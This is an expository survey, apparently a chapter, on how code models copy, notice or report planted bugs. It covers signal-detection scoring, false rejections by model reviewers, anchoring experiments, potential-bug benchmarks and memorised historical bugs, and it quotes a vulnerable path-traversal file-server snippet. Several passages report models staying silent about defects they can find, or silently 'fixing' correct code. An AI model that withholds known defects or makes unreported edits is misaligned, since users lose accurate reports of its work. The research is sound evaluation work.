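A model can copy a defect and warn the user about it in the same answer, so warnings need a separate score. A warning counts only if it appears in text that reaches the user, such as a chat answer, an agent's final report or a comment in the new code. The experimenter therefore has to look for warnings before stripping comments from the code.

The simplest method is to search for keywords. *An Empirical Evaluation of Locally Deployed LLMs for Bug Detection* (2026) searched the model's answer for words that appear in the repaired lines but not in the buggy version, and described the results as an approximation. This method would fail for `sum_first`, because changing `range(n - 1)` to `range(n)` introduces no new word. Searching for "off-by-one" instead would miss "the loop leaves out the last value" and would accept "I checked for off-by-one errors and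 found none".

A better method is to give a judge a description of the planted defect and ask whether the answer identifies it. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on code reviews in *SWR-Bench*. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When human experts and model judges matched reviews to a list of known issues, kappa was between 0.71 and 0.87 for every pair of judges. The researchers also asked people to choose the better of two reviews. Choices based on matched issues agreed with people's choices at a kappa of 0.53 to 0.62, compared with 0.31 to 0.45 for a judge that scored each review out of ten. BLEU, a measure of word overlap, agreed with people's choices less often than expected by chance.

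Rating how useful a comment is would not measure whether the model noticed the planted defect. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found that 78.0% of the comments from the commercial reviewer Gemini Code Assist were useful, but the tool detected only 8.1% of the known defects. When they had three model judges score the same comments, the judges generally agreed on which version of a review system was better but gave different absolute scores. The judge Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the majority of three expert developers on 71.7% of 60 comments, and the experts often disagreed with each other. The same judge should therefore score every condition, and people should check a sample of its scores.

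Some answers will be borderline. A model might write "I used slicing instead of `sum_first`" without giving a reason, or mention that `sum_first` adds n − 1 values as if this were intended. In both cases the model hasn't told the user that there is a defect, so neither answer counts as a flag under the definition used here. The experimenter should decide how to score such cases before seeing the results, and apply the same rule to the matched control.

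### False alarms and sensitivity

A model that flags every function would flag every planted defect. As *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) puts it, "A test that scores only hits rewards suspicion." The matched controls measure false alarms, such as a complaint about the loop in a correct `sum_first`. A warning that `sum_first` crashes when n is larger than the list is true of both the defective and the correct version, so it counts as neither a hit nor a false alarm.

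Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, combines the two rates into a sensitivity index called d′. Let $H$ be the hit rate, $F$ the false-alarm rate, and $z$ the function that converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F).$$

In another invented result, a model flags the planted defect in 20% of defective contexts and raises a false alarm in 6% of matched controls. Its d′ is $z(0.20) - z(0.06) \approx -0.84 - (-1.55) = 0.71$. A model that can't tell the two kinds of context apart has a d′ of 0, whether it flags none, half or all of them. Because $z$ is infinite at exactly 0% or 100%, researchers usually add half a case to each count and one to each total. With this correction, a model that flags everything gets a d′ of exactly 0 if there are equal numbers of defective and clean contexts.

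A second quantity, the criterion, measures how much evidence the model seems to need before it speaks up:

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right].$$

The model in the example has a criterion of about 1.2, and a positive value means that it is biased against flagging. A second model that flagged 50% of defective contexts and 24% of clean ones would also have a d′ of about 0.71, but its criterion would be only about 0.35. It would distinguish defective code from correct code about as well as the first model but flag both more often.

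Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, found this pattern in a different task, deciding whether to use a software tool. Two models had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely used the tool even when it should have, and the other used it most of the time. The researchers could also shift a model's criterion without significantly changing its sensitivity. A model that detects defects fairly well could therefore still have a low flag rate because its criterion for reporting them is strict, and further training might change that criterion.

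### Reviewers that reject correct code

False alarms are very common when models review code. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models a task description and a program, and asked whether the program met the description. The more than 700 tasks came from three public collections, including HumanEval, and each task had a correct program and a buggy one.

The models often rejected correct programs, and some did so much more often when they had to explain their answers. On HumanEval, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct programs when it only had to answer yes or no, 58.5% when it also had to give a reason, and 73.2% when it also had to offer a fix for any program it rejected. It accepted four of the 164 buggy programs with the plain question and none with the longest prompt. With the half-case correction, these counts give a d′ of about 2.6 for the plain question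 and 2.1 for the longest prompt. So the longest prompt made GPT-4o much more likely to reject programs and somewhat worse at telling correct ones from buggy ones.

Other models reacted differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 26.2% of the correct HumanEval programs with the plain question and 36.0% with the longest prompt. Asking Mistral Small 3.1 for a reason made it reject fewer correct programs and accept more buggy ones. Across all the models, nearly half of the reasons for rejecting correct code were broad claims of faulty logic, often without an input that would show the fault. Another 14.1% cited a requirement that wasn't in the description.

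Newer models still reject correct code, although the best ones rarely do. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested twelve models on hardware designs written as code. Together they rejected correct designs 325 times and missed bugs 59 times. Eleven of them missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but the share of correct designs that models rejected ranged from 2% to 59%. A benchmark with only buggy designs would have made most of these models look almost equally good.

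Review benchmarks have begun to include clean code. *Sphinx* (2026) has 50 bug-free changes among its 500, for which the expected answer is "No comment". Zeng and colleagues used 500 clean changes and 500 that needed work, matched in size so that a model couldn't tell them apart by length. They counted every comment on a clean change as a false alarm. This is stricter than counting only complaints about the planted defect's location, and it can penalise a model for finding a real problem that the researchers missed.

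An agent can also act on a false alarm by "fixing" correct code without mentioning it. Jin and Chen's method for correcting false rejections can help detect this. They ran both the original program and the model's proposed fix on tests, and overturned the rejection if the original passed and the fix either behaved identically or broke something. On HumanEval, this cut the average rate of false rejections from 54.8% to 16.3%. An experimenter can run the same comparison on any edits an agent makes to the matched control.

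### Asking about the defect directly

A model that doesn't flag a defect may be unable to find it, or may be able to find it but not mention it while doing another task. To separate these explanations, the experimenter can give the model the same context again without the request for new code, and ask whether the code contains any errors.

*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) used this design in radiology. Each of 64 written scenarios described a lung nodule and an unrelated danger to the patient's life, such as trapped air pressing on the lungs. When the prompt asked for all significant findings, the models almost always reported the danger. When it asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the danger in 8% of scenarios and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. Shin counted an omission only if the same model had reported the danger when asked for everything,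 so omissions couldn't be explained by an inability to recognize the danger.

For code, the two answers to each defective context give four possible results.

| | Finds the defect when asked | Does not find it when asked |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged it during the task** | Able to find it, and reported it | Inconsistent, perhaps because of chance |
| **Did not flag it during the task** | Silence | Inability |

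Suppose the model in the invented example flags 40 of 200 planted defects during the task. When asked directly afterward, it finds 150, including those 40. So it was silent during the task about 110 defects it could find, and it could not find the other 50. Among the defects it could find, the rate of silence is 110/150, or 73%. Without the follow-up question, a scorer could not separate the 110 from the 50.

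The wording of the question can change the result. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) compared several ways of asking a model about grammar errors. The neutral wording was "Does this text have any grammatical errors?" Others told the model that there were errors, or how many. A hint can increase false alarms as well as hits. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a model checked written chains of reasoning for mistakes. It found 31% of omitted steps when asked a general question and 79% when the prompt described the possible kinds of mistake, with no increase in false alarms. When the prompt was aimed at omissions, it found 90%, but false alarms on clean reasoning rose from 20% to 50%. A neutral question about code is therefore the safer choice, and the experimenter should ask it about the matched control too.

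The self-review experiment by Blain and Noiseux shows why the control matters. They gave models 89 of the models' own programs, each with a security flaw that a mathematical solver had proved, and asked for a security review. The models identified 70 of the programs (78.7%) as vulnerable. Blain and Noiseux, who founded the company behind the analysis tool, concluded that models can recognize flaws that they still write. But the experiment had no safe programs for comparison. If the models had also called 60% of safe programs vulnerable, d′ would be about 0.54, compared with about 2.4 if they had called 5% vulnerable.

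The question should also cover the same code that the model read during the task. Agents that audit whole repositories recover under 1% of a set of known bugs, according to *PROBE* (2026), so a question about the entire project could make a model that didn't mention a defect seem unable to detect it. A general answer such as "this function is wrong" isn't enough. When GPT-4o correctly rejected buggy HumanEval programs in Jin and Chen's study, its explanation described the symptoms correctly 98.2% of the time but the type of bug only 59.1% of the time. For `sum_first`, the answer should at least mention that the loop stops one value early.

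Asking the model about the code in a fresh conversation is better than asking after it has written `mean_first`, when it might take the question as a hint that it made a mistake. Even in a fresh conversation, finding the defect when asked doesn't prove that the model noticed it while writing `mean_first` and kept quiet, because the question may prompt a search the model didn't do earlier.

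## Do code models write worse code when they are shown buggy code?

Codex wrote worse code when it was shown buggy code, as Chen and colleagues had predicted. In their 2021 experiment, they wrote a subtly buggy solution to each of 30 HumanEval problems. They then gave Codex 158 HumanEval tasks, each preceded by three solved examples drawn at random from those 30 problems, excluding the task itself. The three solutions were either all correct or all buggy. Codex also attempted the tasks with no examples, for comparison.

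The bugs included off-by-one errors and single-character slips. The buggy code compiled and often ran without errors, but it returned wrong answers. One of the functions, `anti_shuffle`, should sort the letters within each word of a sentence. Its buggy version contains this line:

```python
return " ".join(["".join(sorted(list(s))) for i in s.split(" ")])
```

The loop goes through the words one at a time as `i`, but the line sorts `s`, which is the whole sentence.

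Some prompts included a comment before the task with the instruction to "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs". Codex's sampling temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses each token, was set low, at 0.2.

Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. Instructing the model to write correct code helped only a little. Chen and colleagues called this misalignment, because the model could evidently write better code than it did.

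The experiment measures whether the model's code gets worse overall, not whether it copies a particular bug. The buggy examples solve different problems from the one the model is given, so a function that counts vowels has no reason to call `anti_shuffle` and no obvious place to repeat its mistake. The score was a pass rate, which doesn't show what kind of bug made a solution fail. The result fits the pretraining explanation, in which a sloppy function is evidence that the rest of the file is sloppy too.

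Chen and colleagues considered another explanation, that the buggy prompts hurt the model's performance because they were so unlike its training data. They thought this unlikely to matter much because GitHub contains plenty of poor code. That is reasonable, but a file with three carefully documented functions, all of them subtly wrong, is probably uncommon even on GitHub.

The gap between scores with correct examples and scores with buggy ones overstates the harm done by the bugs. Codex did better with correct examples than with none, so part of the gap comes from the help that correct examples give. The gap would also widen with model size even if every model lost the same fraction of its score, because a small model that solves 5% of the tasks can't lose more than 5 percentage points.

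### A wrong version of the same function

In *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, Jones and Steinhardt (2022) used the psychological idea of anchoring to develop a way to trace what a model takes from faulty code. In a classic anchoring experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below a given figure, and then asked them to estimate it. The median estimate was 25% when the given figure was 10%, and 45% when it was 65%.

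To anchor a code model, Jones and Steinhardt put a wrong version of the requested function in front of the task. The wrong version began with the first few lines of the correct solution and then went astray. Applied to `mean_first`, with one correct line, the prompt would look like this:

```python
def mean_first(values, n):
    total = 0
    for var in [values, n]:
        print(var)

def mean_first(values, n):
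    """Return the mean of the first n values."""
    total = 0
```

The model continues from the last line. Most HumanEval solutions don't need a loop that prints the function's inputs, so if one appears in the output, it very likely came from the wrong function.

With one correct line, Codex solved 47.2% of the tasks without the wrong function and 29.9% with it. It wrote the start of the printing loop, `for var in`, in 60.6% of its solutions. That figure includes the 39.4% of solutions that copied the wrong function exactly and the 21.2% that combined the loop with Codex's own code.

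The mixing was clearer with a different ending, in which the wrong function joined its inputs into a string called `tmp` and returned it. When the prompt contained six lines of the correct solution, 44.6% of Codex's outputs included `return tmp`, but only 12.3% were exact copies. CodeGen, an openly available model from Salesforce, copied more often. With the printing loop and eight correct lines, 63.8% of its outputs contained the loop and 55.3% were exact copies.

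Both models reproduced the planted defect itself. The results hardly changed when Jones and Steinhardt gave the two functions different names. The shared opening seems to matter more. When the prompt contained no correct lines, Codex scored 34.1% with the wrong function and 32.9% without it, so the wrong function did no measurable harm. Repetition may partly explain the effect of the shared opening. In the example above, the model has just read `total = 0` for the second time, and the first time, the printing loop came next.

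Unrelated code could reduce accuracy even more. In another experiment, Jones and Steinhardt preceded the task with a different HumanEval problem whose solution was just `pass`, a Python statement that does nothing. Codex's accuracy fell from 32.9% to 3.0%, and `pass` appeared in 92.7% of its outputs, compared with 9.7% normally. Unlike the anchoring functions, this preceding function had a docstring, as the task did, which may have made the pattern "docstring, then `pass`" easier to continue.

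The comparison prompt in these experiments had no preceding function, so the accuracy figures do not cleanly isolate the effect of the preceding function's content. A matched control is hardly possible for anchoring, because a correct version of the same function would give away the answer. Traces of the wrong function in the output are therefore better evidence of anchoring than the drop in accuracy.

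### A bug inside the unfinished function

Programmers also make mistakes in the function they are asking the model to finish. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) studied this case in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*.

An unfinished function can't strictly be wrong, because later lines may make up for a mistake. Dinh and colleagues therefore defined a potential bug. Let h be the specification, s a correct beginning of the program, and c a completion such that s followed by c satisfies h. A potential bug is a small edit that turns s into s′, such that s′ followed by the same c no longer satisfies h. With a different completion, s′ may still satisfy h.

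Their example is a HumanEval problem about a bank account that starts at zero. The function `below_zero` should return `True` if a series of deposits and withdrawals ever takes the balance below zero. The correct loop contains `balance += op`, and the altered one contains a minus sign:

```python
def below_zero(operations):
    balance = 0
    for op in operations:
        balance -= op
```

CodeGen continued with the usual check, `if balance < 0`. The function then wrongly returns `True` for two deposits of 1 and 2. The check `if balance > 0` would have worked for every input, because the altered loop reverses the sign of the balance throughout.

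Dinh and colleagues built two sets of such tasks. For buggy-HumanEval, they replaced one operator in a correct solution with its opposite, such as + with − or < with >=, and kept the altered program only if it failed a test. They then cut the program off after the altered line, and again after each later line except the last, so one altered program could yield several tasks. This produced 1,896 tasks from 107 problems. Because 180 of the tasks came from a single problem, the researchers averaged within each problem before averaging across problems. As a matched control, they cut the correct solution off at the same line.

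The second set, buggy-FixEval, contains real mistakes from programming contests. Each item pairs a rejected program with the accepted one that the same person submitted afterwards, and the model receives the first half of one or the other. The two first halves had to differ by fewer than 20 characters, to rule out complete rewrites. The researchers inspected 492 pairs by hand and kept 292. In one of the kept pairs, the contestant had to check whether a word ends in the letter s but left out the quotation marks around `"s"`, so the program compared the last letter with a variable `s` that held the whole word.

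The models were CodeGen and InCoder, two openly available families from 2022 that were pretrained to continue text but not trained to follow instructions. The table gives pass@1 on buggy-HumanEval, in percent.

| Model (parameters) | Correct beginning | Beginning with a potential bug | No partial code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen (350 million) | 43.0 | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| CodeGen (2 billion) | 54.9 | 3.1 | 9.3 |
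| CodeGen (16 billion) | 68.9 | 4.4 | 20.2 |
| InCoder (1 billion) | 41.1 | 0.5 | 3.9 |
| InCoder (6 billion) | 50.6 | 1.0 | 6.9 |

Correct partial code helped the models, but a single wrong operator in it made every model do worse than it did with only the problem description and the function header. The real mistakes in buggy-FixEval had a similar effect. CodeGen-2B scored 37.8% with correct partial code, 4.3% with buggy code, and 8.6% with only the problem statement and the code that reads the input.

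These figures also help interpret the Codex result on model size. In CodeGen, the gap between scores with the correct and the altered beginning widened from 42.3 points in the smallest model to 64.5 in the largest, but the share of the score lost to the bug fell slightly, from 98% to 94%. The gap can therefore widen even if larger models cope a little better.

### What the fall to 3.1% measures

To find out why CodeGen-2B failed, Dinh and colleagues looked at tasks that it could solve with the correct beginning but not with the altered one. In about 90% of them, its most common completion was the same in both cases. The model wrote what would normally come next, as if the operator had not changed. Dinh and colleagues suggest that it ignored small changes or fell back on common patterns from its training data. (Training data can supply the bug as well, as when GPT-3.5 wrote a faulty call from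 a project's history in *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025).)

Another test shows how much of the drop this explains. The researchers took the completions that CodeGen-2B had written for the altered beginnings and attached them to the correct ones. On buggy-HumanEval, 40.8% of these combinations passed. The fall from 54.9% to 3.1% therefore has two parts:

- The model's own lines got worse, which cost 14.1 points (from 54.9% to 40.8%).
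- The altered operator above those lines made otherwise working code fail, which cost 37.7 points (from 40.8% to 3.1%).

Most of the loss thus comes from building on the defect. This failure differs from the one in the Codex experiment, where the model's own code got worse even though the task didn't depend on the buggy examples. Even the 14.1 points may overstate the decline, because a completion that makes up for the wrong operator will fail when the operator is right.

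The same test gave a very different result for the real mistakes in buggy-FixEval. Only 4.6% of the completions passed when the researchers attached them to the correct beginnings, compared with 4.3% with the faulty ones. If the mistakes had not affected CodeGen-2B's completions, the figure should have been near 37.8%. The completions must have changed, but it is hard to tell how. The model may have adapted to the faulty code or written worse code in general. The correct and faulty beginnings may also have differed in a variable name or ended at different points, so that a completion for one would not fit the other.

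A more basic problem is that the model could only add code at the end. Some tasks are impossible under that rule. Take the HumanEval problem that asks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a threshold. The procedure for buggy-HumanEval can produce a beginning that contains these lines:

```python
                distance = abs(elem - elem2)
                if distance >= threshold:
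                    return True
```

The operator should be `<`. Given the numbers 1, 2 and 3 and a threshold of 0.5, the function returns `True` as soon as it compares the first two numbers, and no code added below can prevent that. The model can correct this only by defining the whole function again. In buggy-FixEval, 25 of the 292 partial programs will print a wrong answer for some input however they are completed. Dinh and colleagues kept them because they fit the definition of a potential bug.

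Other buggy beginnings can still be completed correctly. In the same HumanEval problem, the correct code has the line `if idx != idx2:`, which stops the program from comparing a number with itself. When the researchers changed `!=` to `==`, CodeGen-2B in one case wrote `continue` on the next line, which skips the unwanted comparison, and finished the function correctly. The model could therefore sometimes respond to a potential bug, but a beginning that requires an unusual continuation is harder to complete.

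The 3.1% therefore reflects both the model's failure to react to the bug and a setup that doesn't let it correct the bug. That setup also affects the comparison with no partial code. Dinh and colleagues argue that a good model should treat a draft as a hint and at worst discard it, so its score should never fall below the 9.3% reached without one, but a model that can only append text can't discard the draft. The result is a fair measure of autocompletion as it worked at the time, but much weaker evidence about a chat assistant or an agent that can change the buggy line.

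### Repairing the code before or after completion

Dinh and colleagues also tried three ways around the restriction. The simplest was to delete the partial code and let the model start again from the description.

Another method was to repair the draft before completing it. A language model compared the probability of each token in the draft with that of the token it considered most likely. In one example, it gave a probability of 0.01 to the draft's `==` and 0.95 to `!=`, and the difference of 0.94 marked the line as suspicious. InCoder-6B then rewrote the most suspicious line, and the code model completed the result. This method found the buggy line in about 82% of the buggy-HumanEval tasks and 53% of the buggy-FixEval tasks. So a language model's probabilities often revealed where the bug was, even though models that simply continued the text made little use of that information.

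The remaining method let the code model finish the function, then passed the whole program to RealiT, a repair model trained to correct wrong operators, variables and constants.

The table shows pass@1 for CodeGen-2B on buggy-HumanEval. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the share of drafts that would have to contain a bug for the method to do better on average than plain completion.

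| Method | Draft with a potential bug | Correct draft | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain completion | 3.1 | 54.9 | – |
| Delete the draft, then complete | 9.3 | 9.3 | 88% |
| Rewrite a suspicious line, then complete | 24.9 | 49.6 | 20% |
| Complete, then repair | 23.6 | 27.7 | 57% |

All three methods help with buggy drafts but harm correct ones. Repairing the finished program halves the score on correct drafts, so it is worthwhile only if more than half of all drafts are faulty. Rewriting suspicious lines before completion is by far the best compromise, because it leaves a line alone unless the gap in probability exceeds a threshold. On buggy-FixEval, a threshold of 0.9 kept pass@1 on correct drafts at 37.0%, close to the 37.8% of plain completion. A threshold of 0.3 lowered it to 14.6% without improving the score on faulty drafts.

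None of the methods came near the 54.9% that CodeGen-2B reached with a correct draft. Even pointing the rewriting model to the altered line gave only 29.6%. The methods helped less on the real mistakes in buggy-FixEval, where rewriting first raised pass@1 from 4.3% to 7.2% and repairing afterwards raised it only to 4.7%. RealiT's training suited it to fixing single wrong operators, whereas a contestant's draft may contain several mistakes or a subtler one.

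Newer models still damage correct code when asked to repair it. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, had several models repeatedly look for bugs and fix them, without telling them whether there were any. The models consistently reported bugs in bug-free programs, and they broke correct programs at a higher rate than they repaired buggy ones. They often ended up in a cycle of making a change, undoing it and making it again. An assistant that repairs every draft before continuing it would therefore still need something like the threshold that Dinh and colleagues used.

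### Repetitions on models of 2025 and 2026

Codex, CodeGen and InCoder are long out of date, so their scores are weak evidence of how often a current model fails. More recent experiments have used stronger models and let them edit the faulty code, though none repeats the older designs exactly.

*Large Language Models for Programming* (Stoica, Rebedea and Mihaescu, 2026) comes closest to comparing a faulty draft with no draft. Stoica and colleagues collected about 3,000 programs that seven people had submitted to the contest site Codeforces and matched rejected programs with the same person's later corrections. Three OpenAI models then either repaired a rejected program or solved the problem from scratch. The table gives the share of problems solved, averaged across the four groups into which Stoica and colleagues divided 356 rejected programs.

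| Model | Repairing the rejected program | Starting from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 76% | 90% |
| GPT-5-mini | 83% | 90% |
| GPT-5.1 without reasoning | 53% | 70% |
| GPT-5.1 | 89% | 96% |

The models still did worse with faulty code than without it, but the loss was much smaller. CodeGen-2B kept a third of its score when continuing from a wrong operator, while GPT-5.1 kept more than nine-tenths of its score when repairing a rejected program. When the human correction had changed very little, GPT-5.1 did slightly better with the faulty code (95%) than without it (93%).

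The prompt's limits on editing also affected the results. The repair prompt told the models to change as few lines as possible and warned that they would lose points for each change. Stoica and colleagues also tried an automatically optimised prompt with more rules about keeping the original code. With that prompt, GPT-5.1 preserved more of the code on average but solved only 84% of the problems. Some of the remaining gap may come from memorisation, since Codeforces problems are common in training data and a model that recalls a solution has an advantage when it writes the code from scratch.

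The prompt identified the program as wrong and included the contest site's verdict, so the experiment tests whether these models can repair a bug, not whether they notice one by themselves.

*Coding in a Bubble?* tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-Coder-Plus and Kimi-K2 by giving them a piece of buggy code, a requirement and the class into which the code had to fit. The models weren't told about the bug, but they were free to change the code, so lack of permission can't explain their failures. In nearly 60% of the 1,250 failures that the researchers examined by hand, the model had copied the bug unchanged. For 50 cases, the researchers also asked the model to explain its changes, and it had not identified the bug in 49 of them. In one case, it replied that it had changed nothing because the code was correct.

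But these context adaptation bugs were unusually hard to see, because each piece of code was plausible by itself. All four models had a higher pass@1 on the study's control, which had ordinary bugs in the same places. GPT-4o scored 55.79% on the control and 49.39% on the context adaptation bugs. Each of the four models also ranked last on bugs it had written itself, which supports the advice to take mutants from a different model family.

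Models newer than Codex also show anchoring, although the recent evidence concerns numerical estimates rather than code. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) tested several remedies on newer models. None removed the effect, and reasoning before answering reduced it most. Confidence also seems to matter. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which models resisted an anchor when they were confident and were swayed by it when they were unsure, regardless of whether they were right.

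A planted bug can change how confident a model is in the code it writes. In one task from *Coding in a Bubble?*, the correct code combined two status flags with `|`, but the supplied code used `+`, which works only for some flags. GPT-4o kept the `+` and assigned it a probability of 100%. When the researchers replaced the `+` with a blank or an obviously wrong `-`, GPT-4o wrote `|` and showed no tendency to choose `+`.

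## Does the defect come from the context or from the training data?

GPT-4o's faulty `+` came from the context, since the model stopped writing it when the supplied code no longer contained it. Usually the source is harder to identify. A model that writes `range(n - 1)` after reading `sum_first` may have copied the mistake, but off-by-one errors are common on GitHub, so it might have written one anyway. A matched control separates the two explanations because the model's training is the same in both conditions and only one contains the planted defect.

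Several well-known results on models repeating bugs come from experiments that had no defective context at all. In effect, they ran only the control.

### Simple one-statement bugs

In *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) used a collection of Java bugs that programmers had fixed by changing a single statement, such as a call to the wrong method. After removing duplicates and fixes that came with other changes, they had 16,899 bugs. For each one, they gave a model the code before the buggy statement and checked whether the model's continuation matched the original bug or the fix.

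The larger of two Codex models wrote the known bug almost twice as often as the known fix, in 4,452 places compared with 2,267. It wrote neither in the other 10,180 places. The researchers read a sample of those continuations and found that about 90% were wrong in some other way.

The collection contains only places where a programmer made a mistake after the same preceding code, so it favours places where mistakes are likely. The result therefore doesn't show that Codex generally writes two bugs for every correct line.

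The ratio also doesn't show that Codex had memorized these bugs. Programmers had fixed all of them by February 2019, and the training data for the Codex models dates from 2020 or later. As Jesse and colleagues point out, a model trained on these projects would most likely have been trained on the fixed versions. But copies of the buggy code can survive in other projects, and nobody outside OpenAI could check what Codex was trained on.

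Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*, did that check for models with largely public training data. They searched The Stack v2, a 68-terabyte collection of public code, for both versions of the same 16,899 bugs. They also compared the models' perplexity on each version, which is lower when the code is more predictable to the model.

| Version found in The Stack v2 | Share of the bugs | How often StarCoder2-7B found the fix more predictable |
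|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67% | 57% |
| Both | 13% | 51% |
| Only the fix | 14% | 62% |
| Only the bug | 7% | 44% |

When generating code, the models wrote the bug more often than the fix in all four groups, including the largest, where the collection contained neither version. A model can therefore write a historical bug without having memorised it. But the models wrote the bug most often where the collection contained only the bug, and having only the fix in the collection helped very little.

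Training on a particular bug therefore seems to matter, though the groups also differ in other ways. Bugs that appeared in the training data without their fixes had survived for an average of 14,152 commits (saved changes to a project), compared with 4,735 where neither the bug nor its fix appeared. A bug that survives that long may look right, so a model could reproduce it without having trained on it. The fixes also tended to be longer than the bugs, which makes the fixes harder to match exactly.

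### How comments changed the result

Jesse and colleagues also added comments to the prompt, written by another language model that had read either the fixed or the buggy statement. In further tests, they told Codex to fix bugs, or showed it both versions of the statement, labeled to show which was buggy. The table gives the results for the larger Codex model. The figures for the comment based on the buggy statement are calculated from the changes the researchers report.

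| Prompt | Known bug | Known fix | Bugs per fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preceding code only | 4,452 | 2,267 | 1.96 |
| With a comment based on the fixed statement | 5,329 | 5,149 | 1.03 |
| With a comment based on the buggy statement | 6,072 | 3,880 | 1.56 |
| With an instruction to fix bugs | 6,228 | 4,814 | 1.29 |
| With both versions, labelled | 6,565 | 6,055 | 1.08 |

The researchers recommend commenting code because even comments based on the buggy version lowered the number of bugs per fix. But the model that wrote these comments had read the statement Codex was supposed to write, so the comments revealed part of it, which a programmer's ordinary comments on earlier code would not do. With the extra information from the generated comments, Codex matched both the buggy and fixed versions more often, and it produced more known bugs in total.

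The second and third rows are more useful because they come close to a matched comparison. The code is the same, and only the source of the comment differs. When the comment was based on the bug instead of the fix, the models wrote 743 more bugs and 1,269 fewer fixes, and all nine models moved in the same direction. So the context affected which version the models wrote, even though it contained only a description of the defect.

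In the last row, the prompt contained both the correct and the buggy statement, each labelled, and Codex still wrote the buggy one 6,565 times. That is 47% more often than when the prompt contained neither. Including the buggy statement may have made Codex more likely to write it, but measuring this would require a prompt with only the fixed statement.

### Recall of historical bugs

*LLMs are Bug Replicators* reports some of the most striking figures on repeated bugs. Its researchers took 546 bugs from Defects4J, a public collection of real bugs in Java projects, and compared the next line that each of seven models wrote with the historical bug and its fix. They report that, on average, 44.44% of the models' buggy lines were identical to the historical bug. For GPT-4o the figure was 82.61%. (The average appears to be too high, since the seven figures in the study's results table have a mean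 of 36.7%.)

If a bug was on line 50, the model received only the first 49 lines, so it did not copy the buggy line from the prompt. The researchers attribute the identical lines to the model's memory of its training data.

The 82.61% is the share of GPT-4o's buggy lines that matched the original bug exactly, 152 out of 184. The researchers counted the other 32 as buggy because they were more similar to the bug than to the fix. GPT-4o's line matched the fix exactly in 151 places. The percentage leaves out another 185 lines that resembled neither version, although many of them were probably wrong as well.

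A second dataset offers better evidence of recall because its bugs date from October 2021 to September 2023, so the models were less likely to have seen them in training. On this dataset, GPT-4o's share of identical bugs fell to 21%, while that of Gemma-7B, a small open model from Google, rose from 15% to 19%. If the newer bugs were just harder to reproduce word for word, Gemma's share should have fallen too. This suggests that GPT-4o had memorized some of the Defects4J bugs, though the two datasets may differ in other ways that affect the models differently.

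Direct tests of memorisation don't settle where a defect comes from. *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?* (Ramos, Canelas and colleagues, 2024) found 80% of the Defects4J projects in The Stack. Given the start of one fixed function, a CodeGen model reproduced the rest word for word, including the comments. Llama 3.1, a newer model trained on far more data, showed few signs of memorisation. But the paper tested only the fixed files, and a model that has memorised the fixed file should be less likely to write the bug.

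Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, renamed more and more variables in a program and looked for a sudden drop in performance, which would suggest that the model had relied on memory of the exact text. Across eight open models, the drops were smaller for Defects4J (0.2 to 0.4 on their scale) than for other bug-repair benchmarks (0.5 to 0.8). They see this as a sign that the models may have learned general patterns, but acknowledge that a model that has read many copies of a program may still recognise it after small changes. Neither study tested GPT-4o on Defects4J.

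A context without the bug can also lead a model to write it. In one example from *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, a line should set `iterator2` from `p2`, but the original programmer used `p1`, and so did GPT-3.5. If the line above sets `iterator1` from `p1`, as the names suggest, the model could have produced the bug by copying that correct line and changing `iterator1` but not `p1`. Programmers make the same mistake when they copy and paste, so an exact match with a historical bug is not proof that the model reproduced it from its training data.

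### A vulnerable file server that nobody showed the model

Security weaknesses can spread in training data for years because the code appears to work. Akhoundali, Rietveld and colleagues (2025), in *Eradicating the Unseen*, studied a common way of writing a small file server in JavaScript. The important lines are these:

```javascript
const uri = url.parse(request.url).pathname;
const filename = path.join(process.cwd(), uri);
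```

The server appends the path a visitor requests to its own folder path. If the folder is `/home/myapp/` and the visitor requests `/../../etc/passwd`, each `..` moves up one level, and the server sends a system file from outside the folder. This weakness is called path traversal (CWE-22).

Akhoundali and colleagues traced the pattern to a code snippet from 2010. It later appeared in programming courses and in Stack Overflow answers, one on a page with over 758,000 views. Some developers warned that it was unsafe, but others tested it and disagreed. The researchers think those tests missed the problem because browsers remove the `..` from an address before sending it. They found 1,756 projects on GitHub that they could attack in this way.

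They then asked eight chatbots, ten times each, to write such a server without using third-party libraries, and attacked the results.

| Request | Vulnerable answers |
|---|---|
| Write a file server | 76 of 80 |
| Follow-up in the same conversation: make it secure | 42 of 80 |
| Write a secure file server, in a new conversation | 56 of 80 |

The first request contained no code, so in those 76 answers the chatbots can't have copied the weakness from the context. It is less certain that they learned it from this particular pattern, because the researchers tested whether an attack worked but didn't measure how closely the code resembled the 2010 snippet. Joining the two paths without a check is also the simplest way to write the server, so a programmer who had never seen the snippet might do the same.

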